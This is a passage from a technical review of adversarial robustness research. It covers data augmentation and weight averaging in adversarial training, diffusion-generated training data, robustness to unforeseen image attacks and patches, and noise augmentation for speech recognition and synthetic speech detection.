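Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by comparing averaging to a vote among several networks. If a network's outputs change almost linearly between its parameters at different times, averaging the parameters has about the same effect as averaging the predictions:

$$f_{\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i}(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_{\theta_i}(x)$$

A vote among models helps most when the models are equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had nearly the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

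The best value of τ also fits this explanation. With CutMix, a longer average was always better, but with padding and cropping, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which covers only about the last 133 steps. Longer averages included too many overfitted versions of the model.

The equation is an approximation, so this evidence doesn't prove that averaging works as a vote. But in a direct test of a real vote, averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points.

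Mixup may do worse than CutMix because it disturbs fine detail across the whole image, while CutMix leaves it intact inside each piece. To test this idea, Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with one edit at a time. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points compared with the median edit, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4. Most other differences were below one point, or about ten images in a validation set of 1,024, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder edits.

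The benefit also depends on the network and the data. CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points on a ResNet-18 but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6, whereas the Wide ResNets improved on both. On SVHN, CutMix gained only half a point, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the images often containing several digits. With 500,000 extra real images, CutMix lowered the Wide ResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by one point but raised the larger network's by 0.7. They think the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn from so much varied data.

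### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023) report in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that well-chosen augmentations can significantly improve both clean and robust accuracy without weight averaging. They find that the effect depends on diversity, or how varied the augmentations are, and hardness, or how difficult the augmented images are to learn. More diversity generally improves both kinds of accuracy. More hardness improves robust accuracy up to a limit, but lowers clean accuracy.

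*AROID* (2023), which builds on this work, explains why making images harder helps only up to a point. Harder images are more difficult to memorise, which reduces robust overfitting, but if they are too hard for the network to fit, both clean and robust accuracy fall. The best level of difficulty therefore differs between networks, which may be why strong colour jitter hurt in Gowal and colleagues' tests and why CutMix lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

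*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports results with and without averaging for networks trained with its own recipe and IDBH, a scheme that combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. The lowest reported accuracy, presumably under the strongest attack, was 51.5% without averaging and 52.3% with it. Neither network got worse towards the end of training. Averaging evidently adds less if the edits have already stopped robust overfitting.

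The evidence is more mixed on whether a larger, more diverse set of edits is better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) studies a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With RandAugment restricted to one type of edit at a time, only contrast changes improved robustness. Solarizing, which inverts the brighter pixels, was clearly harmful by itself but still helped as part of the full set. On the ordinary CIFAR-10, however, Rebuffi and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.5% by removing solarizing and two other harmful edits from RandAugment.

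One compromise is to combine light and heavy edits. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a method that trains on one lightly edited copy of each image and several heavily edited ones. The light edits keep the network accurate on images like the originals, and the heavy ones add variety. Each copy needs its own attack, which adds computation, so the method limits each attack to two steps.

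### Generated training images

Diffusion models can generate new images, whereas crops and patches only rearrange those already in the dataset. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. For adversarial training, a developer can train a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, use it to generate a much larger set, and then attack both the real and generated images.

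Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues ran an early test of this approach in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and developed it in a later paper led by Gowal. They first looked for the real image nearest to each edited picture. Pictures made by Cutout, CutMix and Mixup mostly resembled training images, while extra real photographs were about as likely to resemble test images as training images, so edits add less new information than new photographs do.

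Generated images raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 57.1% to 63.6%. The best result with 500,000 outside photographs was 65.9%, so the generated images closed about three quarters of the gap. Adding simple edits to the generated images raised accuracy only slightly more, to 64.2%.

Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues extended the method in 2023 with a better diffusion model and many more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares its method with that of Wang and colleagues. The table combines figures from the 2026 paper with those of Rebuffi and colleagues, all for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

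| Adversarial training with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 84.3 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 86.2 | 57.5 |
| 500,000 extra real images | 89.4 | 63.1 |
| 1 million generated images | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| 20 million generated images | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 20 million generated images and Huang and colleagues' method | 93.2 | 67.9 |

The rows also differ in training details, such as duration, so the gains are not due to the images alone. All the networks trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, and the robust accuracies were measured under attacks of the same type and size.

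It isn't clear why generated images help so much. Huang and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in a 2024 scaling study, largely credit the images' quality. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the essential factor. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that a network trained on generated images needs fewer dimensions of its internal representation to classify clean images.

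### Learning from the diffusion model itself

Huang and colleagues' method also uses the diffusion model's internal representations, which they found to be varied and moderately robust. For each training image x, the attack produces a perturbed copy x̂, and the classifier computes its internal representation h(x̂). The diffusion model, whose parameters stay fixed, computes its own representation d(x) from a slightly noisy version of the original. A small extra network g translates between the two, and training rewards similarity:

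$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h(\hat x)),\,d(x)\big)$$

Here L_adv is the usual adversarial loss, sim is cosine similarity and λ is 1.2. The classifier has to extract roughly the same features from an attacked image as the diffusion model extracts from the original. The diffusion model is not used after training, so prediction takes no extra compute.

With 20 million generated images, Huang and colleagues' method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%, or about 55 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, since three runs varied by only 0.03 points. A different change to the training loss, called IKL, reached 67.75% on the same network, but its clean accuracy was a point lower.

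The diffusion model itself seems to help. In a test with one million generated images, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a similar network trained to classify noisy images rather than denoise them. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% they report without guidance from either network.

### The highest scores and their cost

The highest CIFAR-10 score in Huang and colleagues' comparison is 72.03%, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained with their method and 50 million generated images. The same network reached 71.31% without their method. The comparison leaves out the models from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study, so 72.03% may not be the record. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at prediction time because adaptive attacks often break them. Its competitive models all use adversarial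 training.

A network with 72% robust accuracy still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attacks limited to 8/255, including about 5% that it gets wrong without any attack. Scores are lower on harder datasets. Huang and colleagues' best results are 37.4% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit and 56.4% on ImageNet at 4/255.

CutMix requires by far the fewest resources of these improvements. Pasting a patch takes very little time compared with running a ten-step attack on every image, and it needs no new data. Generated images require a diffusion model, storage for a large image set, and longer training. The recipe with one million generated images used 400 epochs, and the one with 20 million used 2,400.

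Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch for CIFAR experiments on four H100 GPUs. At that rate, 400 epochs take about 53 GPU-hours and 2,400 take 320, excluding the time to generate the images. The larger recipe gains about four points but takes six times as long to train. Doubling the training time with only one million images gains 0.6 points, so most of the improvement seems to need both more images and longer training. Huang and colleagues' own method gains half a point and adds about 4% to the training time, or 13 GPU-hours on the largest Wide ResNet-28-10 run.

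## Does robustness gained on one image attack carry over to attacks not trained on?

Researchers usually test an adversarially trained classifier with the same type and size of attack that it trained on. An attacker may instead warp the picture, shift its colours or stick a printed patch on an object. Some robustness carries over to these attacks, but the amount varies widely between attacks. In a comparison of 16 defended models under 180 attacks, every model failed almost completely against at least one attack.

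### How ImageNet-UA works

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for testing models on attacks their developers had not prepared for. The paper gives the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads.

Most of the attacks search step by step as PGD does, but they adjust the settings of a distortion instead of changing pixel values directly:

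$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here A is the distortion, δ its settings and ε the size limit. In the snow attack, δ controls the intensity of the snowflakes. Light snow optimised in this way causes more errors than heavy random snow, so the test is much harder than the random snow test in ImageNet-C.

The benchmark has six attacks, and Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on any of them:

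- ℓ1 limits the sum of all changes to the pixel values, so it can change a few pixels a lot.
- Elastic moves pixels short distances, which warps the picture.
- JPEG changes the frequency values that a JPEG file uses to store a picture.
- Fog adds haze in an optimised pattern.
- Snow adds optimised snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the picture with striped noise.

A model's score on an attack compares it with models that trained on that attack. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced this score as UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

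$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy at one of six distortion sizes, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack achieved at that size. For the elastic attack, the ATA values average 67%, so a model with an average accuracy of 33.5% scores 50. Testing at several sizes matters because one ℓ2-trained network appeared to resist mild warping well but failed under stronger warping.

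### What ℓ∞ training carries over

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, followed by UAR scores. An ℓ2 limit of 2,400 pixel levels allows every pixel value in the image to change by about 6 levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean of six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
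| ℓ∞, up to 4 levels | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 8 levels | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16 levels | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32 levels | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, up to 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations triples the mean score on the held-out attacks, but the carry-over is far from complete. Training directly on any one of these attacks gives a score above 80 on it, and often above 90. Increasing the ℓ∞ training perturbation from 4 to 16 levels raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the held-out mean by almost five. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore choose the 16-level network, even though it is worse on average against the held-out attacks.

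These scores are probably generous, because each test attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label instead of just any error.

In a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and chose eight for the main score, four of them new. Wood overlays wood-grain rings, Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel lowers the resolution block by block. The new score is the average accuracy at one medium strength, and a study with human viewers had checked whether images were still recognisable at that strength.

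The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. The two adversarially trained networks are ResNet-50s. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a newer, larger network with no adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ℓ∞-trained (8/255) | ℓ2-trained | ConvNeXt-V2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 87.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
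| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 |
| Mean of the eight | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 |

ℓ∞ training adds about eight points on average, but almost nothing against Kaleidoscope and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline, as Kang and colleagues did. In this table, however, its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%.

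ConvNeXt-V2-large has the highest mean of the four but no resistance to ℓ∞ perturbations. Good results on unfamiliar attacks therefore don't require ℓ∞ robustness, and an ℓ∞ score is a poor substitute for testing on other attacks.

### Ordinary augmentation under the same attacks

The results for augmentation differ between the two versions of the benchmark. Kang and colleagues found that AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2. Against the elastic attack, the ResNet-50's score rose from 24.9 to 38.8, as its average accuracy rose from about 17% to 26%. AugMix made no difference against the JPEG attack. Pre-training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mean score by less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

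In the later version, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged only 1.8%, hardly better than an ordinary network. CutMix did better, at about 6%. DeepAugment with AugMix did best on held-out corruptions in Mintun and colleagues' comparison. The early score includes very small distortions, which probably account for some of AugMix's benefit.

Augmentation helps more when combined with adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, an image-blending method. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the average over attacks not used in training.

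| Training | Clean accuracy | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix adds six to eight points against attacks that neither method trained on, and clean accuracy rises as well.

### Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

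Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. They show that such pairs can exist even in a simple classification task.

Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature that always equals the label, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of ±300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

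Now consider two attacks:

- An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to 0.06. It moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so together they look exactly like the other class. It can barely change the strong feature.
- An ℓ1 attack can make changes that add up to 2. This is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 300.

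A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attack. But no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is what guessing would achieve. After the ℓ∞ attack, inputs labelled +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Inputs labelled −1 have exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so answering "+1" more often on such inputs raises accuracy under one attack and lowers it by the same amount under the other.

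Tramèr and Boneh trained image models on several perturbation types at once, including a combination of ℓ∞ changes and spatial shifts. These models usually had 5 to 10% additional error compared with models trained on each attack separately. The increase was much larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where gradient masking added to the problem.

Joint training on two attacks can give poor results for reasons other than a conflict between the attacks. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image in two ways and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. A network trained jointly on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks scored 44 and 62 on them, respectively, while a network trained only on the same size of ℓ1 attack scored 59 and 87. The second network did better on both, so a conflict between the attacks cannot explain the joint network's low scores, and the training procedure must be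 at least part of the cause. Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 did not lower scores in this way, but it used twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best held-out mean only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### The worst case across 180 attacks

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured the average and worst-case robustness of 16 CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The nine types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two kinds of JPEG attack, and an attack limited by an estimate of how different two images look to people. None of the models had trained on all nine.

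For each attack P, a model's accuracy is divided by acc\*(P), the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack:

$$\text{average}=100\times\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \text{worst case}=100\times\min_P\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

The best average score was 67.76, so robustness carried over substantially to most attacks, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since acc\* cannot exceed 100%, that model's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing with ten classes.

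Warping was generally the hardest type to resist. The best average was 38.48 on the elastic attack and 50.35 on the other warping attack. Dai and colleagues also trained ResNets of different sizes and found that some common ways to improve ℓ∞ robustness did not help here. Smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because resistance to elastic attacks declined. Adding a million generated images raised the average considerably but had little effect on the worst case.

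One very strong attack setting out of 180 can determine the worst-case score, but the score is still relevant because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

### Methods that widen coverage

The model with the best average in MultiRobustBench was trained with extra data on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, using a second network that learns which noise to add to the training images. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54. A network trained on ℓ2 perturbations with a million generated images scored 65.44, between the two, so a model can get a high average without training on several types of attack.

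Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same noise-learning method on their CIFAR-10 attacks and report a score of 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single perturbation type. In another of their tables, networks of the same design score 41.5% with ℓ∞ training and 45.8% with ℓ2 training. Compared with those figures, the gain is 5 to 10 points, which seems a safer estimate than 30.

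Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on how different the attacked image x′ looks from the original x:

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

The distance d compares an image classifier's internal representations of the two pictures, as a stand-in for human judgement. A single limit on d can allow small warps, colour shifts and pixel noise together, so the developer doesn't need to list each type. On 100 ImageNet classes, training with this limit raised average accuracy on Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks from 22.6% for the best ℓ2- or ℓ∞-trained network to 26.2%. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised it to 29.5%.

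In MultiRobustBench, perceptual training with a similar penalty had the best worst-case score, the 3.30 mentioned above, and perceptual training alone scored 3.04. Both networks were only about 72% accurate on clean images. The method protects against more kinds of attack, but it still leaves weaknesses that an attacker would look for.

Developers can also update a model when a new attack appears. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes continual robust training, a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that adds attacks to training over time and uses a penalty on the network's class scores to help it stay resistant to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues tested more than 100 combinations of attacks. According to *AUTO-ART*, the method helps a model retain earlier robustness but gives no guarantee against types of attack outside its training. Until the model is updated, its only protection against a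 new attack is whatever carries over from training on earlier ones.

### Training data and model size

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them with six groups of alterations: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic versions of ImageNet classes. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the alteration.

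When they fitted each factor separately, ten times more data went with a success rate 3.16 percentage points lower, and a model ten times larger with one 13.39 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data. When they fitted both factors together, the result was

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

On this estimate, increasing the number of images from 1.2 million to 22 billion lowers the success rate by only about two points, while making the model ten times larger lowers it by 12.5 points.

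The lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was against the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from 142 million selected images. A SigLIP2 model of almost the same size was no more robust, despite training on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of images, but the two models also differ in their training methods, so the comparison cannot show whether selection was the cause.

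None of the alterations used a model's gradients, so the results mostly describe average-case robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network, does well on many unfamiliar alterations but has zero accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack.

Zimmerli and colleagues also ran a small controlled test of carry-over, fine-tuning three ResNet-50s on a dataset in which half the images had a semi-transparent pattern of shapes over them. The networks became more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours. Six human participants recognised more than 93% of the pictures even with the patterns at their strongest setting.

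### When "unseen" means a new patch from the same method

An adversarial patch is a visible square that an attacker can print and place in a scene, for example to hide an object from a detector. Incremental Patch Generation (*IPG*; Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) is a faster way to make patches for adversarial training. The usual method optimises one patch on all the available images, which took 49 hours for a YOLOv5 object detector. IPG optimises a patch on a small random sample of the images, saves it, then continues from that patch with a new sample. It made 25 patches in 113 hours, about 11 times as many per hour.

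The IPG patches had an average attack success rate of 0.600, compared with 0.669 for the single patch. Both rates count every object the detector missed, and it missed about 40% of objects even without a patch. If the detection settings were the same, the IPG patches increased misses by roughly 20 percentage points and the single patch by roughly 27.

Lee and colleagues report that training on IPG patches makes a detector more robust, and that the patches cover a wider range of weaknesses than the usual method finds. The meaning of such a result depends on which patches the test uses. Suppose a developer trains on 20 of the 25 patches and tests on the other five. Those five are unseen as pictures, but they share the training patches' size, target detector and goal of hiding objects, and each began as a modified version of an earlier one. Success would show that the detector had not just memorised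 20 pictures. It would say little about a patch from a different method, and even less about warping or colour changes. (Claims about unseen prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text for a language model, can be ambiguous in the same way.)

Lee and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector's parameters. Testing that case requires optimising new patches against the retrained detector, even if the search method stays the same.

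### How much robustness carries over

The best-documented carry-over is between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, both of which make small changes to pixel values. In Kang and colleagues' results, the best ℓ∞-trained network reached 83% of the best ℓ2-trained network's score under ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ2-trained network reached 89% of the best score under ℓ∞ attacks. Carry-over to warping, weather and overlays is smaller and much less reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s gained 8 to 12 points on average, but almost nothing on some attacks. Broader training can add several more points to such averages, but every model in MultiRobustBench fell below chance-level accuracy under its worst attack.

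## What does augmentation buy for speech and audio models?

Speech recognisers trained on noisy, echoing recordings make fewer mistakes in noise, and training on telephone-quality audio can similarly help detectors of synthetic speech work on phone calls. As with images, the benefit is largest for conditions that resemble the augmentations used in training, and optimised attacks still usually succeed. Compression poses an extra difficulty for detectors because it can remove the traces that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech, or leave similar traces in real speech.

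### What the audio edits simulate

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that follows the sound wave at the microphone. To simulate a noisy street or a humming fan, a developer adds a second recording to it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, sets the strength:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

P is the average of the squared values. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

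Reverberation simulates a room, where sound reaches the microphone directly and also by way of the walls. A room impulse response h is what a microphone picks up after one sharp click. Convolution then puts any recording x into that room:

$$y[n]=\sum_{k}h[k]\,x[n-k]$$

Reverberation adds fading echoes to each moment of speech. *RT*60 is the time these echoes take to fade by 60 dB. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses measured rooms with *RT*60 values from 0.2 to 1.3 seconds. It cuts each altered clip to its original length and restores its original energy, so that changes in length or energy can't affect the comparison.

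Codecs compress sound for storage or transmission. A developer can simulate a phone call or voice message by encoding a recording with a codec and then decoding it. Many telephone codecs use 8,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz, so a recording made at 16,000 samples per second loses the upper half of its frequency range.

Playing a recording 5% faster shortens it and raises its pitch. Time stretching changes only the duration, and pitch shifting changes only the pitch. All three simulate differences between speakers.

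*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) alters a recording's spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the recording has at each frequency and time. It stretches parts of the grid along the time axis and blanks out bands of frequencies and spans of time, so the recogniser has to work from what remains. These changes don't simulate anything in particular. To draw a time mask, as *MultiMed-ST* (2025) describes, the software picks a random length between zero and a set maximum, picks a random starting point, and sets everything in that span to zero. If the maximum is 40 steps of 10 milliseconds, a mask can hide up to 0.4 seconds, about the length of a short word.

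RawBoost works on the recording itself and needs no library of noises or rooms. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, designed it for telephone speech, with three kinds of distortion:

- Convolutive noise weakens up to five randomly chosen frequency bands and adds harmonics, which are extra tones at multiples of the original frequencies. This imitates codecs and transmission lines.
- Impulsive noise picks up to 10% of the samples and changes each by a random amount in proportion to its own value. It imitates clipping, overloaded amplifiers and similar recording faults.
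- Stationary noise is a steady hiss with a random mix of frequencies, at an SNR of 10 to 40 dB. It imitates loose cables and electrical interference. (The printed formula makes the hiss louder as the SNR rises, which must be a misprint.)

### Speech recognition in noise and under attack

The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With SpecAugment, Park and colleagues reached 6.8% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 5.8% when they added a language model. The best earlier system had 7.5%. The systems differ in more than their augmentation, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of SpecAugment alone.

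Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained each of four speech recognisers three times on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, first without augmentation, then with speed changes of 5%, and then with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They tested each trained model on 300 noisy recordings and attacked it 300 times.

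The attacker knows the recogniser completely and wants it to output a chosen sentence ŷ. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\hat y\big)+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the recogniser f is close to outputting the chosen sentence, and the second keeps the perturbation quiet. In one example, a line from an audiobook was transcribed as "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery". The table gives percentages for training without augmentation and with all the edits. An attack counts as a success only if every word matches.

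| Recogniser | Word error rate in noise, no edits | Word error rate in noise, all edits | Attack success, no edits | Attack success, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.39 | 5.12 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| seq2seq 1 | 19.52 | 11.51 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| seq2seq 2 | 21.08 | 14.35 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Transformer | 19.91 | 18.85 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Augmentation removes a large part of the errors that noise causes in the two seq2seq models but barely changes the other two. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that wav2vec's pre-training data already included noisy speech. The test noise came from the same sources as the training noise, so these gains were measured only under familiar conditions.

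They conclude that noise augmentation also improves adversarial robustness and should be standard practice, but the results support a much weaker claim. Even with the largest improvement, the attack still succeeds 74% of the time, and two of the four recognisers output the attacker's chosen sentence every time. The failed attacks on seq2seq 1 were often partly successful too, since its transcripts had an average word error rate of only 14.9% against the attacker's sentence.

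A fairer argument for augmentation is that it can force an attacker to use a louder perturbation. With augmentation, attacks on seq2seq 1 needed about 2.7 dB more energy relative to the speech. But the wav2vec results make it hard to attribute this gain to the added noise. Training wav2vec on speed changes alone nearly doubled the peak amplitude the attacker needed, and adding noise and reverberation to the training removed that benefit entirely.

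Training on adversarial examples can also make speech recognisers more robust to ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) generated one-step gradient perturbations from the current model during training and found that the recogniser coped better with noise and changes of recording channel. Combined with teacher-student training, in which one network is trained on another's outputs, the method cut the word error rate on one noisy benchmark by a relative 23%.

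Speech recognition models now handle moderate noise fairly well. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Gaussian noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall word error rates, while strong reverberation raised them for some models. Optimised attacks remain a serious problem, and compressing the input first does not reliably stop them. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) report attacks on audio language models that survive lossy compression, including in formats not used to create the attack.

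### Detecting synthetic speech over the telephone

A synthetic speech detector classifies a recording as real or machine-generated speech. Researchers usually report its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fake speech as often as it flags real speech. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting spoofed speech. The 2021 edition tested detectors on speech that had passed through telephone networks and various codecs, some of which the organisers kept secret. The permitted training data contained none of these effects. Tak and colleagues trained the same detector, RawNet2, with different edits to the training audio.

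| Edits in training | EER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.50 |
| RawBoost: convolutive noise | 7.22 |
| RawBoost: impulsive noise | 6.09 |
| RawBoost: stationary noise | 7.85 |
| RawBoost: convolutive, then impulsive noise | 5.31 |
| SpecAugment: time and frequency masks | 8.25 |
| WavAugment: added noise | 13.38 |
| WavAugment: dropped sections, missing bands and added noise | 7.32 |
| WavAugment: pitch, reverberation, dropped sections and added noise | 15.66 |

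The best RawBoost setting cuts the EER by 44%, although the detector never trained on a real telephone codec. RawBoost's designers knew the test would involve telephone lines, so the result shows robustness to new examples of an expected kind of distortion.

The WavAugment results show that training on realistic edits can make a detector worse. One possible reason is that detectors rely on faint traces of the generator, which heavy noise or a pitch shift may cover up. The edited recording is still correctly labelled "fake", but it may contain little evidence for that label. This can't be the whole explanation, because added noise did harm when used alone but not when combined with dropped sections and missing bands. Tak and colleagues report only one figure per combination, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

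### What happens with neural codecs

A conventional codec such as MP3 follows fixed rules about which parts of a sound people can hear. A neural codec uses two trained networks. The encoder turns speech into a short sequence of codes, and the decoder builds a new waveform from them. Some speech generators use the same kind of decoder to produce their output.

Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed three existing test collections through seven neural codecs and kept the original labels. They ran seven published detectors on this audio and on speech compressed with conventional codecs (MP3, AAC or Opus) at several bit rates. The table gives EERs in percent for two of the detectors. "12K" is the lowest bit rate for the conventional codecs, and the last column averages over the seven neural codecs.

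| Test collection | Detector | Original | Conventional, 12K | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81 | 4.42 | 9.28 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | AASIST | 0.83 | 13.13 | 7.54 |
| In-the-Wild | RawNet2 with RawBoost | 37.48 | 41.03 | 35.94 |
| In-the-Wild | AASIST | 43.02 | 51.51 | 38.33 |
| Fake-or-Real | RawNet2 with RawBoost | 38.95 | 42.66 | 45.67 |
| Fake-or-Real | AASIST | 44.13 | 26.80 | 24.13 |

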